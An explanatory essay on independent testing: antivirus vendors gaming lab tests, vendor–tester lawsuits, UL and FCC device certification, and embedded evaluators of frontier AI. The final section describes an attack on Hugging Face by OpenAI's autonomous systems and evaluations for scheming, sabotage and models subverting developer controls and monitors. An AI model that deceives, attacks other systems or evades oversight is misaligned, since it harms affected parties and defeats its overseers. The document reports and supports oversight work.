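An antivirus program compares files with known malicious code and monitors running programs for suspicious behaviour. Vendors add detection for new threats at least daily, so the version tested is out of date by the time the report is published. Many programs also check unfamiliar files against data on the vendor's servers. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an association of antivirus vendors and testers, explains in *Best Practices for Testing in-the-Cloud Security Products* (2016) that testers cannot freeze such a product, because part of it runs on computers outside their control. As a result, they can no longer test products one after another in identical conditions or rerun an old test.

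The test samples go out of date too. Suppose a program misses 40 of 1,000 new viruses on Monday. It may send some of the suspicious files to its vendor, which adds all 40 to its list by Friday. The program would then get a perfect score on a second test with the same samples, even if it were no better at catching the following week's viruses. Testers therefore have to keep collecting new samples.

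The test method also affects the score. For its *File Detection Test March 2014* (2014), the Austrian laboratory AV-Comparatives scanned a fixed collection of malicious files with each product connected to the internet. It also scanned clean files and gave lower awards to products that raised false alarms, because a program that flagged every file would catch every virus. But a scan of stored files may miss defences that act only when a program starts. AMTSO's *Best Practices for Dynamic Testing* (2016) calls it more realistic to run live malware on a computer and see whether the product stops it.

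Most tests use the product's default settings, because most people never change them. A vendor that gives the laboratory different defaults can therefore raise its score without improving what customers get.

### What the laboratories found at Qihoo

Some of the evidence was already public. In 2014, AV-Comparatives had warned that Qihoo's English and Chinese versions were "completely different products" with different engines, the components that detect malware. In April 2015, a user in the forum thread *AV-Comparatives* (anon, 2015) quoted a note from the laboratory's latest report. According to the note, the tested English version used an engine licensed from the Romanian company Bitdefender, without Qihoo's own engine, QVM.

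The user had found the tested version on Qihoo's Chinese-language website, but the download started at 20 to 30 kilobytes a second and slowed almost to a halt near the end, so it could take two or three days. A reply in the same thread, apparently from AV-Comparatives, defended the test on the grounds that Qihoo had officially published that version.

On 20 April a Chinese article accused AV-Comparatives of tolerating cheating. Unnamed sources told China Daily that the article prompted the investigation (He, 2015, *Qihoo 360 says to quit test amid AV-C's cheating accusations*). The article appeared on a platform owned by Baidu, one of Qihoo's competitors, but the laboratories confirmed its main point.

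AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST of Germany and Virus Bulletin of Britain published their findings on 30 April 2015 in *AV‐Comparatives, AV‐TEST and Virus Bulletin comment on allegations of inappropriate behavior*. Every product Qihoo submitted had the Bitdefender engine on and QVM off. As far as the laboratories could tell, every version generally available in Qihoo's main markets had the opposite settings. They said their test data showed that the public versions' settings gave considerably weaker protection and made false alarms more likely. Qihoo also admitted to turning on detection of cracked software for the tests and directing the product's queries to servers closer to the laboratories.

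The laboratories revoked all the certifications and rankings they had given Qihoo that year. According to Tom's Guide's *'Cheating' Chinese Antivirus Firm Blames Cultural Differences*, the company had just tied for first place with Bitdefender and Kaspersky in an AV-TEST ranking. The tie with Bitdefender is less impressive because Qihoo was using Bitdefender's engine.

### Qihoo's defence

Qihoo gave several answers. In a statement reposted as *Qihoo and testing labs multiple engine technology explained*, it said that it had declared the configuration when it submitted the product and that the laboratories had confirmed it. AV-Comparatives' note supports part of this, because it shows that the laboratory knew which engine it was testing, though it may not have known how few people could get that version. The laboratories said that Qihoo admitted the difference from users' default settings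 only after several requests.

The company also said it left the Bitdefender engine off for the public because most of its users had less powerful computers. That is a sensible reason to leave out a second engine, but it doesn't explain why Qihoo turned off its own engine for the tests. Doing so probably reduced false alarms, and more false alarms could have kept Qihoo from winning awards.

Qihoo's strongest complaint was that the tests counted popular and harmless Chinese add-ons as malware. It also said that all Chinese vendors modified their products for foreign laboratories. A test designed around Western users may be a poor guide for Chinese users, but Qihoo could have asked for a separate, clearly labelled result. AV-TEST later published results this way. Its *Qihoo 360* page lists two certificates from October 2017 for the same product, one with the default engine and one with the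 Avira and Bitdefender engines.

Qihoo announced that it would withdraw from all three laboratories' tests, according to the South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute*. Qihoo was back in a Virus Bulletin test by April 2016.

### Tencent's list of files to skip

Qihoo accused two Chinese competitors, Baidu and Tencent, of similar cheating. The laboratories found markers containing the names of test laboratories in both companies' software, and similar markers in Qihoo's. They found no evidence that the markers gave Baidu or Tencent a significant advantage, and accepted both companies' explanations.

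AV-TEST then found a different problem at Tencent. Antivirus software slows a computer because it checks files as programs use them, so AV-TEST also measures speed. Tencent's software recognised certain files and programs used in this measurement by name and skipped them. When testers renamed their tools, the software became much slower, as iTnews reported in *Security vendor Tencent found cheating in tests* (2015). The slowdown is strong evidence that the software relied on names, because renaming a file should have almost no effect on the work of scanning it.

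The shortcut could also have put users at risk, because malware with the right name might have escaped a scan. John Hawes of Virus Bulletin said in The Register's *Tencent stripped of antivirus rankings for cheating on tests* (2015) that Tencent's list seemed to change whenever the testers changed the applications they used. He suspected Tencent's software was sending information about the tests back to the company. The laboratories revoked Tencent's affected awards for 2015 and promised stricter controls on all participants. AMTSO condemned Tencent's conduct as unethical, according to iTnews.

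### Buying the product anonymously

Laboratories have practical reasons to get software from its maker, which can supply a working licence and confirm that the version is current. The three laboratories got Qihoo's software from the company because it was not widely available outside China, according to Computerworld's *Antivirus test labs call Chinese security company cheat*. But a maker that supplies the copy can choose one that makes its product look better, much as an AI company can choose which version of a model to enter on a public leaderboard.

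A tester can avoid this problem by using another name to buy or download the version that most customers use. Downloading any public version is not enough, because Qihoo had put its special version on a public website. A tester in China who installed the product Qihoo was promoting to ordinary users would probably have noticed that the wrong engine was on.

Renaming the test files exposed Tencent's shortcut. Testing an anonymously obtained copy would not have, because the shortcut was in all the company's recent public versions. Anonymous copies also would not stop software from detecting the test itself, as Volkswagen's did. In a reader's comment on Graham Cluley's *Anti-virus product caught cheating by independent testing agency*, the antivirus researcher Vesselin Bontchev recalled an old scanner that was programmed to assume it was being tested once it had found more than five different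 viruses.

If a product relies on remote servers, its vendor could recognise a laboratory's internet address and give better answers to its queries than to a customer's, even if both have the same program. The tester would need to hide its identity when connecting to the servers as well as when buying the product. The laboratories did not accuse Qihoo of giving them better answers, but its use of nearby servers shows that a vendor can treat a laboratory's queries differently.

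Buying a product anonymously is a good way to check that the tested copy is the same one customers get, but testers also need to vary their tests. They can do both without the vendor's help, at least for consumer software. Vendors of business software often sell only under contract, and the contract may forbid testing.

### CrowdStrike's attempt to stop a report

NSS Labs, a testing company in Texas, faced this problem with Falcon, a security product for businesses from the American company CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike hired NSS in April 2016 to test Falcon privately, but considered the results inaccurate. According to Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019), one complaint was that the tests had identified legitimate programs such as Skype as malicious. NSS then planned a public test, using a copy of Falcon it had obtained through another company,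 Constellation.

CrowdStrike sued NSS on 10 February 2017, four days before NSS was due to present its results at a large security conference. It argued that its standard terms barred Constellation from sharing the software and prohibited "any competitive analysis". In *CrowdStrike, Inc. v. NSS Labs, Inc.* (2017), the US District Court for the District of Delaware refused to block the report. The judge saw no evidence that NSS knew about Constellation's contract. Any breach by Constellation had already happened, and an order against NSS could not undo it.

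The judge also thought that CrowdStrike could publicly dispute a wrong result, and that testers could hardly stay in business if any dissatisfied vendor could stop publication. The judge cited a 2016 law that voids clauses in standard contracts that stop customers from assessing a product's performance, but only to show that the public had an interest in such tests. The judge did not decide whether the law applied to CrowdStrike's terms.

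NSS published the report, which gave Falcon a poor grade. In May 2019 it retracted the result and apologised as part of a confidential settlement, saying that its testing had been incomplete and that it had not properly configured Falcon "with prevention capabilities enabled". A statement made to settle a lawsuit is weaker evidence than an independent review, but NSS had already acknowledged that the results were partly incomplete.

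If the retraction is accurate, NSS tested CrowdStrike's product in a configuration that left out important protection, the opposite mistake from that of the laboratories that accepted Qihoo's overly flattering configuration. Default settings are also a poorer guide for business products, because a company's security staff often choose the settings themselves. CrowdStrike could have pointed out the error before the test if the two companies had been cooperating.

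### Who should write the rules for testers

AMTSO had been developing rules for that kind of cooperation. Its members moved a draft standard forward in May 2017, after what Jacob (2017) called "several recent controversies in published tests" in *AMTSO Membership Approves Major Step Forward in Testing Standards*. The resulting *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (AMTSO, 2019), now in at least its third version, sets out how testers and vendors should behave during a test. AMTSO says the standard is meant to make testing fair for vendors and transparent for customers.

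In September 2018 the testing company NSS Labs sued the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) and three vendors, CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET, under US antitrust law. NSS alleged that the vendors had organized a boycott by agreeing to let only testers that followed the AMTSO standard test their products. It said vendors had easily outvoted testers when AMTSO adopted the standard. CrowdStrike called NSS a "pay-to-play testing organization" that obtained products by fraud. According to the National Law Review, AMTSO replied that anyone could join, although it had three times as many vendors as testers.

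AMTSO also claimed a partial exemption from antitrust law that Congress created for standards bodies. The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019) urged the court not to grant the exemption without evidence. The exemption requires a balance of interests, and voting does little to ensure that balance if one group can always win. The department did not say that AMTSO had broken the law.

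In August 2019, the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed NSS's claims in *NSS Labs, Inc. v. CrowdStrike, Inc. et al* but allowed NSS to revise them. According to a summary by AMTSO's own lawyers, Schwabe's *Ruling Dismisses Antitrust Claims Against AMTSO*, the standard was voluntary and outvoting testers was not coercion. The judge did not decide whether the exemption applied. TechTarget reported that the ruling did not clear every vendor of conspiracy, because Symantec had not challenged that allegation at this stage.

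NSS dropped the case that December. NSS Labs (2019) said that AMTSO had become "more fair and balanced" and that vendors were working better with testers. NSS had also just lost the first round of the case, which is a reason to doubt this explanation. AMTSO then asked the court to make NSS pay its legal fees.

The Falcon test supports the vendors' case for some influence over testing. A tester can easily misconfigure a complex product, and a bad grade may cost its maker sales long before anyone corrects the grade. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, also argued that testers have their own commercial interests, since NSS sold its reports. But if the largest vendors all avoid testers that reject their preferred rules, a voluntary standard can become almost compulsory. A tester may then accept an easier test to keep access to their products.

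Vendors can correct mistakes without choosing the copy to be tested or deciding whether the report is published. A tester could buy the product, show the vendor the settings, ask for written objections, and publish those objections beside the results. The vendor would still learn that a test was coming, so the tester should keep the samples and the date secret.

NSS closed in October 2020 and blamed the pandemic, but former employees told TechTarget that its financial troubles had begun earlier (*NSS Labs ceases operations amid financial turmoil*). NSS had not charged vendors to take part in its public group tests, and had relied partly on selling reports and private testing for income.

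## UL and connected devices

UL, the American company formerly called Underwriters Laboratories, certifies electrical goods and sends engineers into factories to check that new units still match the sample it tested. That works for a kettle, but the maker of a connected oven can replace its software long after it has left the factory. UL has written separate standards for safety software, remote updates and network security. In December 2024 the FCC, the US telecommunications regulator, chose UL to lead a national cybersecurity labeling program for connected devices. UL gave up that role a year later, after the FCC opened an inquiry into UL's ties to China.

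### From fire insurance to factory visits

In 1893 fire insurers sent an electrical engineer, William Merrill, to inspect the wiring at the Chicago World's Fair. Electric light was new, and insurers were paying for fires from bad wiring. The following year, Merrill used insurers' money to open the Chicago testing laboratory that became UL. The laboratory had good reason to be strict, because its backers lost money when a product it had approved burned down a building. Manufacturers' fees later replaced the insurers' funding, so UL now depends on the companies whose products it tests, as TÜV Rheinland does.

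UL moved its testing and certification work into a for-profit company in 2012. That company, now called UL Solutions, has traded on the New York Stock Exchange since April 2024. A separate organisation, UL Standards & Engagement (ULSE), publishes the standards.

A manufacturer may put the UL mark only on products that meet UL's requirements and match UL's description of them. UL Solutions' *UL Mark Surveillance requirements* (2023) explains how the company checks this. Its field engineers can enter a factory without notice whenever it is operating. At each visit they pick products at random and compare them with the description. They also check the factory's test records and the accuracy of its instruments, and may send samples to a UL laboratory. If a product doesn't match, the engineer issues a "variation notice" and the manufacturer has to resolve the problem. Manufacturers must also keep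 records of the materials and parts they use. These checks would have made PIP's secret change of gel much harder to hide.

Suppose a connected oven has software that keeps it below 250°C. UL's field engineer visits the factory and finds the right insulation, wiring and temperature sensor. A month later the manufacturer sends out an update with a mistake in it, and some ovens overheat when their owners preheat them by phone. Every oven already in a kitchen still carries the UL mark, and the engineer's next visit will cover only the ovens the factory is making then.

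Random sampling is also less useful for software. A careless worker may spoil one oven in fifty, and regular samples will eventually include one. A software mistake is in every copy, so examining more ovens adds nothing unless someone tests the affected function. UL must specifically authorise any new mark on a refurbished product, but a remote update can replace part of a product's software while the old mark stays on.

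Certifiers of connected devices have not agreed on what a certificate should cover. *Large-Scale (Semi-)Automated Security Assessment of Consumer IoT Devices* (2025) lists the options as a single sensor, a whole device, or a device with a specific version of its firmware (built-in software).

### Three standards for software

The standard UL 1998 covers software whose failure could cause a fire, an electric shock or an injury, such as the program that limits an oven's temperature. *Software Safety and Certification* (Cox 2004), a talk by a UL engineer, explains how UL dealt with changes. A change was not allowed to add a risk, and could affect a known risk only by reducing it. UL examined new features and bug fixes in a "maintenance review", for which the manufacturer repeated the risk analysis and tests for the functions that affected safety. UL then issued a new report and certificate.

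Manufacturers can more easily keep a certification valid by separating the safety code from the rest of the software. The certificate then names only the version of the safety code, so it stays valid when an oven's clock is redesigned. The OpenSSL project keeps its certified module small for the same reason. UL's engineers check the version identifier during factory visits, but it is weaker evidence of unchanged code than the hashes election officials use.

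ULSE's *Software in Programmable Components* (2013) was designed for products without a network connection. Its scope excludes the risks of remote updates and cyberattacks and refers manufacturers to UL 5500 and UL 2900.

UL 5500, first published in 2018, covers the delivery of software updates. UL Solutions' *Testing Programmable Components and Safety Systems* describes a sequence that begins with a secure connection and ends with a check that the update has installed completely. The new software must also be compatible with the hardware. UL Standards & Engagement's *Standards Matter* raises concerns about attackers who disguise malicious code as an update.

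For the oven, this would stop a stranger from sending false software and should prevent a power cut from leaving half an update in place. It might not catch the manufacturer's own mistake about the temperature limit. Underwriters Laboratories' *Standard for Safety for Remote Software Updates* (2018), known as UL 5500, doesn't cover how a company develops its software. Manufacturers should use it together with the product's own safety standard, so someone still has to judge the new version against that second standard. UL 5500 is also voluntary for consumer goods, and the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Internet of Things (IoT) / Connected Products* lists it with UL 2900 among the voluntary standards.

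UL 2900, which UL launched in April 2016, deals with attacks. UL scans the product's software for known vulnerabilities, analyses the source code, and tries to break in. It also feeds the program malformed data to see whether it fails, a method called fuzzing. The product must have basic protections such as secure storage and access controls.

Boing Boing's *UL has a new, opaque certification process for cybersecurity* (2016) quotes Ken Modeste, who led UL's cybersecurity services, telling the news site Ars Technica that vendors had to report any software change during the assessment so that UL could evaluate it before issuing the certificate. Vulnerabilities that emerged in the twelve months after certification were a harder problem. Vendors would have to patch them securely and promptly, but Modeste did not explain whether UL would test the patches. Requiring vendors to patch is better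 than penalising them for it, as the rules for US government encryption do, but it means that customers may soon be running software UL has never examined.

### The dispute over a standard for sale

Security researchers objected that they could not read UL 2900 without paying for it. The Security Ledger's *UL Charges for Cyber Standards, Draws Scrutiny* (2016) gave the price as $402 to $500, while Walsh's *IoT Security Certification, With a Catch* (2016) gave it as $800. Brian Knopf of I Am The Cavalry, a group of security volunteers, argued that researchers could not check or improve a standard they could not see. Rob Graham, who ran a security company, called the lack of a review copy "weird".

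UL replied that anyone could buy the standard and that the fee paid for its development. It had consulted more than 30 experts, including staff of the Department of Homeland Security and the FDA, and said it welcomed suggestions. Joshua Corman, the founder of I Am The Cavalry, was more sympathetic than Knopf. He thought the standard would push companies with no security towards having some, particularly if insurers began to ask for it.

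Selling standards is normal, and UL was right that this one was not secret. The $500 price is very little for a manufacturer, but unpaid researchers find many of the flaws in connected devices, and few of them will buy a document to criticise it. A reader who did buy a copy could not simply publish it for others to examine.

The standard's difficulty may have limited its use more than its price did. Laurens van Oijen, a UL manager, later admitted that UL 2900 had "set the bar too high" for most consumer companies, according to CNX Software's *UL IoT Security Rating System Ranks IoT Devices Security* (2019). In May 2019 UL introduced a five-level rating, from Bronze to Diamond. Bronze gives makers of cheap cameras a level they can reach, though some shoppers will probably notice the UL name without noticing the level.

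### Certified apps with serious flaws

Adwait Nadkarni's research group at William & Mary, a university in Virginia, examined whether certified products were secure. Mandal, Ami and colleagues studied phone apps that control connected devices in *“Belt and suspenders” or “just red tape”?*. An attacker who gets into such an app may be able to see through its owner's camera. The researchers could find only 11 certified apps, all for Android and approved under the standard of ioXt, an industry alliance. UL had not certified them.

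The researchers converted each app back into readable code and searched it by hand for ten common mistakes in using encryption. They ignored outside libraries and counted a mistake only if the app could reach the code containing it. They found 35 vulnerabilities in nine of the 11 apps.

These varied in seriousness. Thirteen involved MD5 or SHA-1, two outdated hash functions. Three apps accepted any digital certificate, the file a server uses to prove its identity, so an attacker could pose as the manufacturer's server. One of them, MSmartHome, did this in its login code, which could let the attacker steal a password and take over every device on the account.

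The app from Tuya, a large platform for connected devices, hid its use of ECB, a weak form of encryption that encrypts identical blocks of data identically and so leaves patterns visible. The code contained the name of a much better method, GCM, and changed its letters by arithmetic to spell "ECB" when the program ran. A reviewer skimming the code would see "GCM". Mandal and colleagues regarded this as an attempt to evade checks. That is the most likely explanation, though the programmer may have wanted to fool an automatic scanner rather than ioXt's reviewers. The researchers tried three scanners, and all of them missed it. Together the scanners raised 772 alarms but found only 22 of the 35 vulnerabilities.

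The researchers found 22 vulnerabilities in 11 comparable apps without a certificate. The certified apps were no safer on these measures, and the mistakes were common ones that a competent reviewer should know. This doesn't show that certification makes apps worse, because the groups were small and companies that seek certification may make more complicated apps.

The researchers still could not prove that any app had broken ioXt's rules. The standard required developers to use verified encryption for network traffic "where possible", without defining what was possible. It required testers to reject apps that requested "excessive" permissions, but let them decide what that meant. All 11 apps requested at least one sensitive permission, such as access to the user's location, without explaining why. Stricter laboratories would therefore have helped only partly, because a manufacturer could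 have disputed almost any refusal to certify.

ioXt had certified the same versions that the researchers examined, so later updates did not cause these flaws. Nor did updates generally remove them. In six of the nine vulnerable apps, the latest version was at least as vulnerable as the certified one. Wyze, which makes cameras, said it had fixed its app, but the researchers found that it had only rearranged the code around the flaw. One app, Eureka, had removed all of its vulnerabilities.

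Mandal and colleagues studied apps, not firmware. They did not attack the apps in use, so some of the flaws may be hard to exploit. *Insecure by Design in the Backbone of Critical Infrastructure* (2023) found a similar problem in industrial equipment, where products certified to the security standard IEC 62443 had flaws that the standard should have caught. One reason was that many certification schemes test only whether a security function works. A tester may confirm that a password opens a controller without checking whether an attacker can get in without one.

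Mandal and colleagues surveyed 173 American users of connected devices. Of these, 156 thought a certified app would be more secure than an uncertified one, although only 19 had heard of any of the relevant standards. But laboratories often compete on speed and convenience, according to a July 2026 account of Nadkarni's research by the podcast Business of Tech.

The researchers proposed testing the laboratories themselves. A regulator could give each laboratory software with known flaws and count how many the laboratory found. Like the repeat measurements in Gujarat, this would check the inspector's accuracy. The test would work best if the laboratory could not tell the test software from a paying client's.

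### The Cyber Trust Mark

In March 2024 the FCC created the US Cyber Trust Mark, a voluntary security label for wireless consumer devices such as smart speakers. Accredited private laboratories would test the products, and companies called label administrators would decide which could carry the label. Shoppers could scan a code on the box to look up the product in a national registry.

The FCC named UL lead administrator in December 2024. UL's tasks included recommending standards and test procedures to the FCC, helping to develop the registry, and speaking for the other administrators (UL Solutions, 2024). UL could also become a label administrator. If it did, it would help write the tests and then compete with other companies to apply them.

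Brendan Carr became chairman of the FCC when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. In June it emerged that Carr had told the agency's national security group to investigate UL. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the FCC was investigating because UL had a partnership with a Chinese company and laboratories in China. Carr spoke of "potentially concerning ties to the government of China".

UL withdrew as lead administrator of the FCC's cyber label program on 19 December 2025. In its letter, UL said it had delivered many of the "foundational elements" of the role and cited unspecified "other considerations", without mentioning the inquiry. In *UL Solutions withdraws as lead admin for FCC cyber label program*, Nextgov could not establish whether the inquiry had influenced the decision or was still open.

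The FCC began looking for a replacement on 7 January 2026 and gave applicants three weeks. *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces 20-Business Day Filing Window* (2026) then invited more companies to apply to become label administrators by 24 February. The FCC had conditionally approved 11 administrators in 2024, but one, CTIA Certification, had left in August 2025. Almost two years after the FCC created the label, no product could carry it, because the others could not award it without accreditation for the programme and the FCC had not finished defining what that accreditation would cover.

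### Foreign owners and political pressure

The FCC had meanwhile tightened its rules for the laboratories that test ordinary radio equipment, such as routers. In May 2025 it voted to stop recognising laboratories and certification bodies that are owned or controlled by companies or governments it considers a security threat. A stake of 10% is enough to exclude a laboratory. In September the FCC began proceedings to withdraw recognition from seven laboratories that it said the Chinese government owned or controlled.

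The case for such rules is stronger for security testing than for radio testing. A laboratory that tests a router's security may receive the source code and will know about flaws before the manufacturer has fixed them, whereas measuring the router's transmissions reveals little that would help a spy. A hostile government could use those flaws, or press the laboratory to overlook a deliberate one. China's 2017 intelligence law requires Chinese companies to help the state, and it may also apply to an American company's partner or staff in China.

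Anne Neuberger, a cybersecurity adviser to President Biden, opposed the inquiry. She told Nextgov that UL had laboratories around the world and that the FCC could require it to test only outside China. That would keep most of the sensitive material out of Chinese laboratories, though UL would still have a commercial interest in staying on good terms with the Chinese authorities, as many American companies do. UL's presence in China was also public knowledge. Another US agency, OSHA, lists a Beijing address on *UL LLC*, its page on the company's recognition as a testing laboratory.

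The inquiry also raises a concern about political pressure. The FCC selected UL under one president and investigated it under the next, without publishing evidence that UL had mishandled a test or passed information to China. A certifier that can lose its position this way may avoid annoying the agency's leaders, for example by not refusing a label to a company they favour. Nobody has shown that this happened to UL, which had not yet certified anything under the programme, and Carr may have had good reasons he could not disclose. Even so, a published limit on ownership is safer than an open-ended inquiry, because a laboratory can tell in advance whether it complies and can challenge a wrong decision.

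The label's future remained uncertain after UL's removal. Paul Besozzi, a telecommunications lawyer, told Cybersecurity Dive that the programme's prospects were doubtful unless Carr made it one of his priorities for 2026.

### Certifying AI from documents

UL now certifies products that contain AI under UL 3115, which UL Solutions published on 31 October 2025. It is an "outline of investigation", a preliminary document that UL can revise faster than a full standard. UL Solutions' *AI Safety Certification and Stewardship Services* explains that assessors consider how robust the product is, how its maker handles data and risks, and how people oversee it. They use UL 3115 alongside the ordinary safety standard for the product, so a robot vacuum cleaner would still need its electrical tests.

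In UL Solutions' *Building Trust in AI* (2026), an interview from May, UL's chief scientist, Robert Slone, said that UL was providing these services "entirely through document review", with no physical testing. Customers send documents that show how they built the system. He also said that "we test how a system responds under different conditions", which is hard to reconcile with relying entirely on document review, unless he meant that UL reviews the results of the customer's own tests.

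Documents can show that a company has no plan for monitoring its product or never checked its data for bias, but they are poor evidence of how a model behaves, especially if the company chose which tests to run and which results to send. In its early work on electrical goods, UL relied on trying to make them fail, and its UL 2900 assessments include attempts to break into the product. UL 3115 certification, as Slone described it, is closer to an audit of a quality system.

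Slone said that the certificate applies to one version of a product, for one use, at one point in time, and does not mean that the product is free of risk. UL expects to monitor certified products and certify them again as they change. This is practical for a robot vacuum cleaner that gets a new model once a year, but much less so for a product whose model changes every week.

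## Who evaluates frontier AI models, and on what terms

Nobody issues a widely recognised certificate for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, although UL will certify a robot vacuum cleaner that contains AI. Instead, a few nonprofits, companies and government institutes test frontier models and publish some of what they find, mostly by agreement with the developers. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic offered much wider access than OpenAI did, but both can still remove evidence from the published reports.

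### The evaluators and their work

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests what models can do and reviews companies' arguments that their models are safe. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. METR was assessing the risk from AI agents that the companies use themselves, so it had to consider how each company worked as well as how its models behaved.

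Apollo Research looks for scheming, when a model covertly works against its developer. Its *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for deception and sabotage. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, builds tools for analysing AI agents and investigates incidents. SecureBio reviews the risk that a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST, also test models, usually under agreements with the developers.

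Little third-party testing of frontier AI models is certification. OpenAI describes its earlier outside testing as open-ended, with each team applying its own methods to a particular capability. For GPT-5, this included testing for scheming, cyberattacks and the planning of laboratory experiments. There was no agreed pass mark, and evaluators could not stop the release if they disliked the results.

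Open-ended testing, with no script to follow, helped California's researchers break into certified voting machines. But results from different evaluators are hard to compare. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, pointed out that repeating a test may require the model's weights (its numerical parameters). Results also depend on the software around a model, which can make a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

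### What the companies promised

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give "ongoing, employee-like access" to embedded evaluators, outside assessors working inside the company. They would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both how it trained models and the finished products. On 12 September, Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Details had recently emerged of an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems.

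News outlets reported at the end of that month that six companies had agreed to outside audits. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) described a voluntary agreement with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* names Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories, and Anthropic says it signed too. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

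Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the accord as a pledge to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". The pledge is weaker than it sounds, because a company could keep it by inviting an evaluator in for a few weeks on terms the company wrote itself. The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

### Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's terms

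Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had started work using its equipment and desks. Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). In the lowest tier, Anthropic supplies only what a narrow study needs and must approve publication. Evaluators in the middle tier learn more and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions. Only METR is in the top tier, with the same publication rights as the middle tier and access like an employee's.

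A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, each with its own subject:

- **Apollo Research** will investigate whether models try to subvert their developers' controls and whether OpenAI would notice.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. It also expects to test the systems that monitor models.
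- **Transluce** will judge how well OpenAI's internal tests detect problems such as deception.
- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the fullest descriptions of an evaluator's terms. The table compares the two organizations' terms with METR's at Anthropic.

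| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Anthropic's level of risk, its incidents and how its safeguards work | One agreed subject per assessor |
| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo Research |
| Systems | About what Anthropic's own risk team can use, except customer data, legally privileged material and, normally, the design of its models | Selected models, test results and records. Transluce can ask for more, and OpenAI decides |
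| Staff | Anthropic encourages employees to talk to METR as they would to a colleague working on the same risks | Apollo Research can talk to pre-approved employees, but must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with anyone else |
| Payment | Anthropic and METR are discussing a trial partly at METR's expense | Transluce accepts no fee. OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace |
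| Conflicts of interest | Evaluators may not own shares in Anthropic or depend on it. The METR team works apart from METR's other staff | Assessors disclose conflicts and observe cool-off periods. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove material in set categories and decides what belongs in them | OpenAI can ask for the removal of confidential material, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
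| Delay | None announced | A disclosure period before publication |
| Veto | None | None over a whole report, but Transluce cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI had asked for time to fix problems before assessors published them. A delay is reasonable for a security hole that attackers could exploit. It is harder to justify for a finding that a company's tests are poor, because publishing that finding helps attackers much less.

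The restriction on internal models matters more. Transluce will examine at least one internal model but can tell the public only about released ones. A developer may use a new model for months before the public can, and this is when embedded evaluators have the greatest advantage over everyone else. Transluce's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about access and redactions, so someone other than OpenAI's managers will have a chance to act on the findings.

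A further rule limits what Apollo Research can publish from conversations. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for two weeks, for example, Apollo Research can publish this only if it finds independent evidence, such as the system's logs, or if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo Research can report the refusal. The rule should prevent mistakes based on office gossip, but it also gives OpenAI advance notice of what its employees have said.

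Anthropic withholds the design of its models from METR because METR also works with Anthropic's competitors, and a leak could do serious commercial damage. Staff can share design information with specific approval if it is relevant to a risk. Lacking this information probably doesn't hinder METR much when it checks for dangerous behaviour, but it could if a new design made a model's reasoning harder to monitor.

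### The case against OpenAI's programme

Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that OpenAI had not done what Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx thought interviews were important because employees can tell an evaluator what it has overlooked.

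OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's assurance work, said the company was giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

That reply is a fair defence of starting small, but it does not answer the complaint that Altman had promised more. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI has a better case that it is meeting the White House accord, as Mowshowitz accepts. It has also given METR some freedom to choose what to investigate within the agreed training run.

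More than 100 researchers and others had set out stricter conditions in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Evaluators would have the same access as a company's highly privileged employees, be able to speak privately with staff, and be protected from retaliation, including by funding that continued after an unwelcome finding. Companies could require redactions only for a limited time. Anthropic's terms come close to meeting the access condition, but OpenAI's do not.

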